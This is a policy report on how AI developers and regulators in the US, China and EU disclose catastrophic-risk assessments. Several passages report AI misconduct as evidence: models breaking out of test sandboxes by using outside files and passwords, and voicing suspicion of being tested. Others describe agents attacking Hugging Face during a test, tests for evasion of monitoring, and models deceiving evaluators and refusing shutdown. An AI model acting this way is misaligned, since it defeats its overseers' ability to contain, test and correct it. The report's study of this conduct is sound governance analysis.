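American companies have also released models without the promised documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but published no model card for about three weeks, and the first version contained little about dangerous capabilities. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one in August. For those weeks, people could use each model without a proper public account of its dangers, as with most of the Chinese results that SemiAnalysis found.

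Anthropic had a smaller delay in February 2026, when it published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 before its separate report on sabotage risk, the document about loss of control. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model shows that the company corrected the card on 6 February and added links to the sabotage report on 10 February.

OpenAI has published documentation for its recent models promptly. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, the launch date given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It published a separate document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), even for an October update to two of its cheaper models. Few Chinese developers publish anything comparable for a flagship model.

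Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026, first to organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Google emphasised its work with the US government on testing before release. The testing may well have made the model safer, but, as with Chinese filings, the public learns little from it unless someone publishes the findings.

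### Models used inside the company

A developer usually starts using a new model internally before it publishes a system card, even though some of the most serious dangers do not depend on a public release. A model that writes a company's software could sabotage it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test.

On 7 August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It published the card with the evidence 27 days later. Before the launch, OpenAI used Astra internally under restrictions that included constant monitoring and encrypted copies of the model.

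Anthropic's Risk Report has a section on unreleased models, and assesses one that it calls only "Model 2" alongside Mythos 5. It also describes a review done before staff start using a model. The report is more useful than a system card for judging the dangers of internal use, because the company can report on a model before releasing it. But reports appear only periodically, so a model can be in use for some time before the next one.

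The gap between internal and public models has already caused a dispute. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejects Anthropic's conclusion about how far its models can automate AI research, citing METR's findings on a newer model that Anthropic had not released. If he is right, a card that accurately describes a released model can still give readers an outdated idea of what the company's newest models can do.

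### Weaker promises to pause

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The company rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

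The argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company achieves little if less careful ones carry on. The careful company would lose customers, researchers and influence over how others behave, and its competitors would still build the dangerous models. The argument against it is that if every company reasons this way, none of them will pause.

The condition also makes a pause unlikely in practice, because the leading companies' models are very close in capability. Tom's Hardware reported that on one general capability index in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Such an index is only a rough measure, but no company could easily claim a significant lead from a difference of one or two points.

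OpenAI made its promises conditional before Anthropic did. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges.

In its April 2025 version, OpenAI also promised to halt development of a model at the Critical cyber level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Astra was the first real test of that promise. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and resumed the work once it met them. OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning.

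These were disadvantages for a company in close competition, and they show that a framework can still affect what a developer does. But OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were adequate, and the public could read its reasons only after the decision to release.

### Mistral

Mistral promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a safety framework but does not appear to have done so. It has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so it does not reject such commitments in principle.

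Z.ai also broke its Seoul promise, but it published a warning and cyber results for GLM-5.3, which is more than Mistral has told the public about the dangers of a flagship model.

Mistral's models may add little danger because they are less capable than the best American ones, and a short published assessment would let others check this. Mistral's release of the weights of its flagship, Mistral Large 3, makes it harder to argue that the danger is small. Mistral has a Western headquarters and access to Western voluntary schemes, but these have evidently not been enough to make it publish an assessment.

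### American open-weight models

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. It published the method and reported that even this version did not reach its High threshold. This test is much more relevant to open weights than a refusal rate because it measures what the model can do after someone removes its refusals.

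Meta keeps its flagship model, Muse Spark, closed, but it released the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, in August 2026. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns developers' model cards into trading cards, includes Muse Glimmer, so Meta appears to have published a card for it. This does not show whether Meta tested what happens when users train the model further, which is the most important thing for an open-weight model's card to report.

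IBM, which also releases open models, has no framework on METR's list, so an American developer of open models can publish as little about catastrophic risk as most Chinese ones do.

### The latest Western flagships

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

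Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. Most of the tasks were impossible without breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But its output more often included suspicions that it was being tested than that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

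The table lists each company's latest flagship model, and GPT-6 Astra because its card is the example above. The launch dates of the newest Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models match TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A dash means no document, result or tester is known, though the developer may have disclosed one. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published biological and cyber results for the earlier flagships that the Future of Life Institute graded in July.

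| Developer and model | Launch | Main document | Cyber tests | Biological tests | Loss-of-control tests | Outside safety tester named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | System card | Yes | Yes; CB-2 not reached | Yes, including sandbox escapes | UK AISI, METR, Frontier Design |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | System card | Yes; Critical | Yes; High | Yes, including evasion of monitoring | — |
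| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | System card | Yes; Critical | Yes; High | Yes, including forbidden targets and evasion of monitoring | SecureBio, Irregular, UK AISI, Apollo Research |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November 2026 | — | — | — | — | US government |
| Meta, Muse Wonder | By November 2026 | — | — | — | — | — |
| xAI, Grok 4.7 | By November 2026 | — | — | — | — | — |
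| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | No risk assessment | None | None | — | — |

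## What do Chinese rules require, and why is so little made public?

Before a company in China offers a generative AI service to the public, it must assess the service and submit the assessment to a regulator. The assessment mostly concerns content and social effects. Government guidance has warned about weapons, cyberattack and loss of control in growing detail since 2024, but companies do not have to follow it. None of the main Chinese rules requires developers to publish a risk assessment.

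### How filing works

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, introduced the filing requirement in August 2023 through its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. According to Zhang and colleagues, the requirement applies to providers whose models could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This probably covers providers of general-purpose chatbots with many users.

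The provider must show that its model upholds "core socialist values", does not discriminate, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable. A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out two steps for showing this. First, the provider documents that its training data complied with the rules, that data labellers followed instructions, and that it has a plan for monitoring the service. It then tests the model for 31 risks covering content safety, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability.

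Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, were Chinese and wanted to offer it as a chatbot. The company would test Heron for the 31 risks and send the assessment to the CAC. If officials there approved Heron, it would appear on a public list of registered services, without its scores. The assessment would not include the company's trial with volunteers, which suggested that Heron might help a novice make a biological weapon, so the officials who approved Heron might know no more about this danger than the public does.

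None of the five risk groups covers weapons, cyberattack or loss of control. A question about making a poison could come up under content safety, but it would test whether the model refuses to answer, not whether it could answer correctly. A February 2024 draft of the standard instructed providers to pay attention to long-term risks, including self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons, but the 2025 standard has no dedicated tests for them.

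Cyberattacks get more attention after a model is launched than before. In September 2025, TC260, the standards body under the CAC, issued guidelines on emergencies involving generative AI. They sort incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks, into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that providers monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. But this monitoring cannot cover copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

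The filing requirement also applies only when a company offers a service to the public. A developer does not seem to need to file a model it uses only internally, and it is less clear whether it must file one it releases only as downloadable weights. Zhang and colleagues cite a *Science* article, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that lists open-source exemptions among the main features of Chinese AI regulation.

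### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. It is a government catalogue of AI risks, with technical and administrative remedies for each. Unlike the safety frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, it commits no particular company to anything.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice carried by the state news agency Xinhua (新华网). *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, reports that 26 research institutes, universities and companies helped write version 3.0.

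| Danger | Version 2.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Warns that terrorists could obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons; advises developers to leave sensitive data on them out of training | Includes all the catastrophic risks in the American debate, according to OhmyNews |
| Cyberattack | Lists cyber weapons among the weapons that AI could help to spread | Warns that AI makes attacks more automated, larger and more intelligent, and could upset the balance between attackers and defenders |
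| Loss of control | Describes an AI system that suddenly becomes far more intelligent, gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power; suggests "circuit breakers" and one-click shutdown | Warns that AI systems which improve themselves could develop beyond human prediction and control; adds a detailed plan for managing agents |
| Open-weight models | Warns that flaws spread from one model to others and that criminals could train malicious versions; recommends better assessment of how flaws spread | Calls for stronger management of safety in the open-source ecosystem and supply chain |

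Version 2.0 went well beyond its predecessor on weapons. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call it perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in knowledge with both civilian and military uses. It advises removing sensitive data. Moonshot did something similar in October 2026 when it removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, though it may have had other reasons. For open-weight models, Version 2.0's remedy is to assess how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Such an assessment does little to stop someone from deliberately retraining a model to help with an attack.

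The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether people can keep control. OhmyNews reports that the document discusses real cases of models that deceived their evaluators and refused commands to shut down. Under the framework's appendix on agents, each agent gets its own identity and only the permissions it needs, a person must approve its riskiest actions, and the operator withdraws its credentials when retiring it.

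Version 3.0 of the framework also covers many risks besides catastrophic ones, including threats to the state's ideological security, damage to cultural diversity, and supply problems caused by other countries' export controls. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and asked which the Communist Party would put first. They note that, so far, control of politically sensitive content has driven the binding rules. A developer could take the framework seriously and still spend most of its time on controlling content.

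### Why the framework is only guidance

Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark regulators may follow. A company that ignores it therefore breaks no law, but may face more difficulty with officials later.

The framework is meant to inform standards that regulators can enforce. Sheehan and Singer compare it with the voluntary AI guidance of the American standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to implement it, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025. Those standards again concern content, however, and the framework's warnings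 about biological weapons have not yet led to a test that developers must pass.

Yearly guidance has other advantages for the CAC. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses TC260's technical expertise and the annual updates to keep its influence over AI policy. Guidance is also easier to revise than a law, which is useful because the technology changes quickly.

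### New laws and rules for agents

China amended its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to mention AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight. Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, interprets the change mainly as a political signal because it creates no new binding obligations for AI developers.

The government has been more specific about agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, developers must improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block improper behaviour by agents and to recover from it. Users should be told what an agent decides for itself and should keep the final say. The policy's Chinese title, given in HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026),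 includes the term "implementation opinions", which is commonly used for policy documents that direct officials and industry but are not statutes.

A mandatory national standard on agent safety would be stronger. China has begun drafting one, and Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told CNA it would be the first of its kind in the world. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. But such a standard could require reliable emergency stops without requiring developers to publish how often agents ignored them.

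China has no comprehensive AI law, although the State Council's 2023 and 2024 legislative plans provided for one. Two groups of legal scholars are trying to influence what it would contain. Concordia AI reports that a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants foundation model developers to monitor and assess "extreme safety risks" and take technical measures against them. A second group, at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls for safety standards at the technical frontier and accountability for extreme risks. Both have shown more interest in catastrophic risk in 2026, but neither group can bind a company, and it is unclear when the government will pass a law.

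Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University make a narrower proposal for a permanent centre that would assess the risks of open-source models and sort the models by how capable they are and how widely they could spread. They argue that these models do not urgently need regulation yet, but that a jump in capability could soon change this. The centre would address the main weakness of the TC260 framework's advice on open weights, especially if it could act before a release.

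| Instrument | Legal force | Provisions on catastrophic risk | Duty to publish a risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures and filing | Binding for public services | No dedicated tests | None |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Cyberattack, loss of control and other extreme risks | None |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | Law | General references to AI risk assessment | None |
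| Agent policy of May 2026 | Government policy | Detecting and stopping improper behaviour by agents | None reported |
| Agent-safety standard | Mandatory once issued; still a draft | Safety of agents | Not yet settled |
| Scholars' draft AI laws | None | Assessment of extreme risks | None reported |

### Why publish so little?

A developer may publish no results because it never ran the tests or because it withheld the results, as DeepSeek reportedly did, and the two cases need different explanations. A Concordia AI survey cited by Zhang and colleagues found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations, which is consistent with the low rate of disclosure that SemiAnalysis later found among individual releases.

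Direct evidence about why companies publish so little is scarce. Some of the best comes from *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), which describes conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July. Most of its sources are unnamed, and several represented companies with an interest in American policy.

### Duties to the regulator

Chinese developers answer to officials, and the public has no formal part in the process. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write version 3.0, said on state television that companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators review them and carry out spot checks. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), the report of his remarks on China National Radio's website, also mentions "social supervision" (社会监督) as part of the system, but none of the three checks Li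 described depends on making results public.

Confidential filing with the CAC is a good explanation for the lack of published results on general safety, because a company that has already satisfied the regulator on toxicity and discrimination gains little by publishing its results. It is a much weaker explanation when it comes to catastrophic risk. The CAC doesn't request dangerous-capability tests, such as biological assessments, as part of filing, so companies are unlikely to have submitted them confidentially.

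Confidential filing also does not prevent a company from publishing other work. Z.ai released its cyber scores for GLM-5.3 and Moonshot released its own for Kimi K3.1 Pro, though both are subject to the same filing rules as other Chinese developers.

### Safety as compliance

Graylin writes that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own. His contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. They said that chemical, biological and nuclear misuse gets little attention, and that loss of control was largely absent from the laboratories' priorities. A company with this attitude would run only the tests in the standard.

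The government has not pushed companies very hard to publish more. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China. A developer that reads such a report has little reason to expect officials to ask about loss of control.

But attitudes vary and are changing. In the same report as Graylin, Paul Triolo describes a major change in Chinese thinking on AI safety since the previous year's conference. HK01 reports that Yang Xiaofang, an agent-security specialist at Alibaba, called at the Shanghai conference for companies to move from passively controlling agents to actively managing them throughout a project's life. ByteDance has set up a new safety department, according to a headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* from October 2026.

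Compliance is still the best single explanation for the tests that companies run, the ones they apparently don't, and the lack of public documents about either. It can also explain why Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute about its deception tests but gave no results, since nobody had the power to require them.

### Compute and staff

Several of Graylin's contacts blamed American export controls. They argued that laboratories short of advanced chips use the ones they have to train and run models, and are more likely to cut corners on testing. Chinese laboratories do lack advanced chips. Practitioners described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the international leaders, and adapting a model to Chinese hardware also takes engineers' time.

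The people who make this argument would benefit if Washington accepted it. Graylin found that export controls and blacklists were the Chinese side's main grievance at the conference. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check the argument against what the companies have managed to do, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on three cyber benchmarks with a total of 2,417 tasks. The four sets of biology questions that OpenAI used to rate GPT-6 Astra contain 646 questions. Answering a few hundred written questions takes little compute compared with training a large model, so a shortage of chips probably isn't why Z.ai didn't run a basic biological test. A shortage of specialists might be the reason, because they are needed to write good questions and judge the answers. Human uplift trials are even harder to run, and the American companies often don't run them either.

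A lack of resources is also a much better explanation for small companies than for large ones. Alibaba has far more money than Z.ai but published less about the dangers of its flagship model. And a lack of resources cannot explain why DeepSeek kept quiet about tests it had reportedly already paid for.

### Frequent open-weight releases

Chinese developers release so many models that nobody could write a full system card for each. That may well explain why so many small variants have no safety results, but not the lack of results for flagship models. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 about three months apart, while OpenAI published safety documents for new models in September, October and November 2026.

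Developers may also use open weights as an excuse for publishing little, since anyone can download a model and test it. CNA reports that Chinese developers promote open models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them. Outsiders can find problems this way, but only after release, when attackers can download the model too.

Openness may make some companies feel that they have already been transparent. This is a guess, because none of the developers' 2026 statements gives it as a reason for not publishing a risk assessment.

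### Distance from the frontier

For several years the best Chinese models were less capable than the best American ones. A developer could reasonably think that a model less capable than a competitor's adds little danger, and leave the expensive tests to the leading developers. Z.ai's behaviour is consistent with this, since it issued its warning only once GLM-5.3 had become much better at exploiting flaws.

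The argument was always weaker for open-weight models, because a slightly less capable model with no working safeguards could be more useful to a terrorist than a closed one.

The explanation that Chinese companies publish little because they trail the frontier is also out of date. CNA reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute. In July, after monitoring 47 frontier models from around the world, Concordia AI warned that such models could now find software vulnerabilities on their own and might be used to exploit them. Yet DeepSeek gave no warning like Z.ai's when it updated V4 Pro. If trailing the frontier had been the main reason for silence, more companies should have started to publish as they caught up.

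### Sanctions and embarrassment

A company that announces a dangerous model gives foreign governments a reason to act against the company. Graylin's contacts most often asked for Chinese firms to be removed from American sanctions, export-control and risk lists, and Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against designations they consider unjustified. While they are lobbying, it would be awkward for either company to publish evidence that its latest model could break into protected computers.

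Governments read such disclosures as threats. China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger the country's critical infrastructure. American officials could just as easily cite a Chinese system card as evidence of a threat.

A Chinese developer that wants to release a model worldwide also has some reason not to publicize that it is unusually dangerous, because Beijing might restrict its export. Graylin notes reports from July that the authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. By late October, Concordia AI was explaining newly introduced controls in its newsletter, though it does not think they mean the end of open weights.

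This shows a motive, but no Chinese developer has publicly said that fear of sanctions stopped it from publishing. Z.ai cited the uncertainties of a changing field as its reason for not publishing its control plan. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about the Kimi K3 incident, which could mean embarrassment, caution or a busy press office. Both companies have also drawn attention to their models' hacking skills, so any fear of sanctions was not strong enough to keep them quiet about those skills. American companies would also fear embarrassment, yet several of them publish unflattering results.

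### A proposal for mandatory safety frameworks

Zhang and colleagues, who work at Chinese, British and American universities, proposed in November 2025 that China make safety frameworks compulsory. They revised the proposal for a conference in June 2026. Its main advantage is that China would not have to wait for an AI law, because the CAC could add the new duties to the filing process.

Each of the assessment's two existing steps would gain a requirement. Along with its documents on training data, a developer would have to keep a safety framework that lists several thresholds beyond the model's current abilities and the safeguards the developer will add at each. Along with the tests for 31 risks, it would have to run dangerous-capability tests and report the results. Zhang and colleagues suggest the Shanghai AI Laboratory's set of tests as one option. The CAC could then refuse to register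 a model whose developer had done neither.

The file would include Heron's trial with volunteers. The official would see that the company could not rule out a dangerous level of help. The official could also check whether the company had installed the filters its own framework required.

The CAC has shown that it can delay launches. CNA reports that Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the Interim Measures. The proposal also fits the leadership's stated aims. Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for AI early-warning and emergency-response systems, and thresholds set in advance are a form of early warning. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases.

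But the government also wants companies to spread AI through the whole economy, and developers already find the existing rules burdensome. A test that can block a flagship model has a more obvious drawback than one that makes the model avoid political subjects. Officials concerned mainly with content may not think the benefits outweigh that drawback.

The regulator would also need people who can judge the results. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said in September 2026 that China still lacked routine professional testing for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. These problems are more familiar than the risk that a model could help make a new pathogen. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has much of the necessary expertise, but Triolo sees little public evidence that the lab can legally demand access to other companies'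 models before release, and those companies might object to being judged by a competitor.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that companies that audit themselves may underreport problems, while government-run rules can become rigid. Thresholds also help only with dangers that someone has thought to measure. If the duty remains tied to filing, it could miss models that a developer uses internally or releases without offering a public service.

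The proposal would not necessarily make much more information public either. It would require developers to keep a framework with their other records and to report test results, but the CAC does not publish the records it currently receives. To change that, the regulator would have to publish each framework and a summary of the test results next to the model's name on its public list.

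## What must be disclosed under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act requires developers to assess and document the dangers of their most capable models and to disclose the results, mainly to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. The only document that every developer must publish is a summary of its training data. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and risk assessments, but only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

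### Two tiers of duties

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* divides the duties into two tiers. The first covers every general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their products. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video.

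Article 53 sets out four duties for the developers of these models. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must:

- write technical documentation that covers how they trained and tested the model and the results of its evaluation;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
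- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

The second tier covers models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to belong there if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, has 200 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the threshold.

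Under Article 52, Heron's developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after Heron reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer can argue that Heron poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its capabilities or number of users. This power is useful because compute is only a rough guide to danger. For example, GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 even though Z.ai built both on the same base model.

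Article 55 adds the duties most relevant to catastrophic risk. It requires developers to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The article's text is available in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*.

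### The exemption for open-weight models

Article 53 exempts developers of some open-weight models from the first two of its four duties: preparing technical documentation and providing information to companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, describe its architecture and use, and license it so that anyone can use, modify and distribute it. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public training-data summary, since outsiders cannot reliably work out from the weights what text the model was trained on.

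The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Their developers have all the duties in both tiers, whether or not they publish the weights.

Some models described as open may not qualify for the exemption. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require certain commercial users to obtain separate permission. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably be excluded because it requires a separate agreement with larger hosting companies, while GLM-5.3-Flash would probably qualify because it uses the plain MIT licence.

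### Who receives each document

The last two documents in the table come from the code of practice and apply to signatories whose models have systemic risk.

| Document | Models covered | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All, except exempt open-weight models | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Information for downstream users | All, except exempt open-weight models | Companies that build the model into their own AI systems | No |
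| Copyright policy | All | No recipient specified | Not required |
| Training-data summary | All | The public | Yes |
| Notification | Systemic risk | European Commission | No, but the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk |
| Serious-incident report | Systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| Safety framework | Systemic risk (signatories) | AI Office | A summary, if necessary |
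| Model Report | Systemic risk (signatories) | AI Office | A summary, if necessary |

The training-data summary mostly helps copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work. It might reveal that the training data included virology papers, but it would not show whether the model can help someone grow a virus. Many developers have neglected even this duty, publishing only sketchy information about their training data or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

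The technical documentation is much more relevant to catastrophic risk. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation must include evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing. But the developer has to provide it only when an authority asks, and Article 78 requires the authority to keep it confidential.

In this respect the European system resembles Chinese filing, although the European documents do cover catastrophic risk. Unlike the AI Office, the Chinese regulator can keep a public chatbot off the market until it approves the service. A European developer can release a model without waiting for approval.

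### The Code's framework

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests developers should run or what they should document. The Commission therefore had independent experts draft the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. The transparency and copyright chapters cover all general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter covers only those with systemic risk. When that chapter came out, its chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

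The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* begins by requiring a safety framework. In it, a signatory must define tiers of risk, explain which risks it considers acceptable, and describe the safeguards it will need at each tier. It must also assign responsibility within the company and explain how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions.

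Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. This estimate is unusually useful for emergency planning. For example, Heron's developer might write that it expects to have, within 18 months, a model that can help experts create new pathogens, and explain how confident it is.

The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

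### The risk assessment

A full assessment has four steps, which Samwald and colleagues require before a model goes on the market:

1. Identify the systemic risks.
2. Analyse each one.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and start again.

In the first step, every signatory must consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others. A signatory that published good cyber tests, as Z.ai and Moonshot did, would therefore still have to consider biological weapons in its assessment.

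The analysis combines tests of the model with other evidence, such as scientific literature and records of past incidents. The company works out how harm could happen and estimates the risk, then continues to monitor the model after release. It also runs simpler tests at set points during development, such as each time training compute reaches a certain level, which can reveal a dangerous capability months before launch.

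The third step is deciding whether to go ahead. Measure 4.2, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) compares with companies' own policies, requires signatories to base decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company sets its own standard for "acceptable", but the AI Office can challenge that standard, a role no outsider has under the American companies' frameworks.

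### The Model Report and outside evaluation

The Model Report is the Code's equivalent of a risk assessment in a system card, but it is written for the AI Office. It describes the model, the tests and their results, and the safeguards. It must also justify the decision to go ahead with the model and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

Heron's report would include the volunteer trial's design and results, and the experts' disagreement about them. Officials could then ask why the company considered the filters good enough.

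The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can accept it up to 15 business days late if the company is acting in good faith and first submits an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. This concession is sensible for a model on the developer's own servers but riskier for an open-weight model, because thousands of people could download the weights in the three weeks before officials see the full results.

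Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. A company can skip these tests if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find a suitable evaluator. In the second case, the Code requires the company to allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception could matter a great deal in biology, where few organisations have the necessary expertise.

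Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires evaluation but does not mention outside evaluators. The Code explicitly requires them, so a company that has not signed it could argue that thorough internal tests are enough.

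### Updates and incident reports

A signatory must review its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss suggests that its safeguards are no longer adequate. The review covers whether the framework is still good enough and whether the company has followed it, including any breaches and the reasons for them.

Each new version needs a log of what changed and why. A company that follows the Code would therefore have to tell the AI Office why it made a change like Anthropic's to the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

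Signatories must also update a Model Report when they have reason to think their original justification no longer holds. For their most capable models, the Code generally requires an update at least every six months.

Serious incidents have shorter deadlines, which start when the company learns that its model was involved. The initial report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. Samwald and colleagues add that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

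### What signatories must publish

Measure 10.2 of the Code comes closest among European rules to requiring companies to publish a risk assessment. Signatories must publish summaries of their framework and Model Reports if, and only to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The summary of a Model Report includes a high-level description of the results and safeguards. Signatories can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards if published or reveal sensitive commercial information.

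Heron's public summary might therefore read: "We could not rule out that the model gives novices substantial help with biological weapons, and we have added filters and monitoring." That would warn the public of the danger, but without the percentages or the trial's design, an outside biologist could not judge whether the company's conclusion was right.

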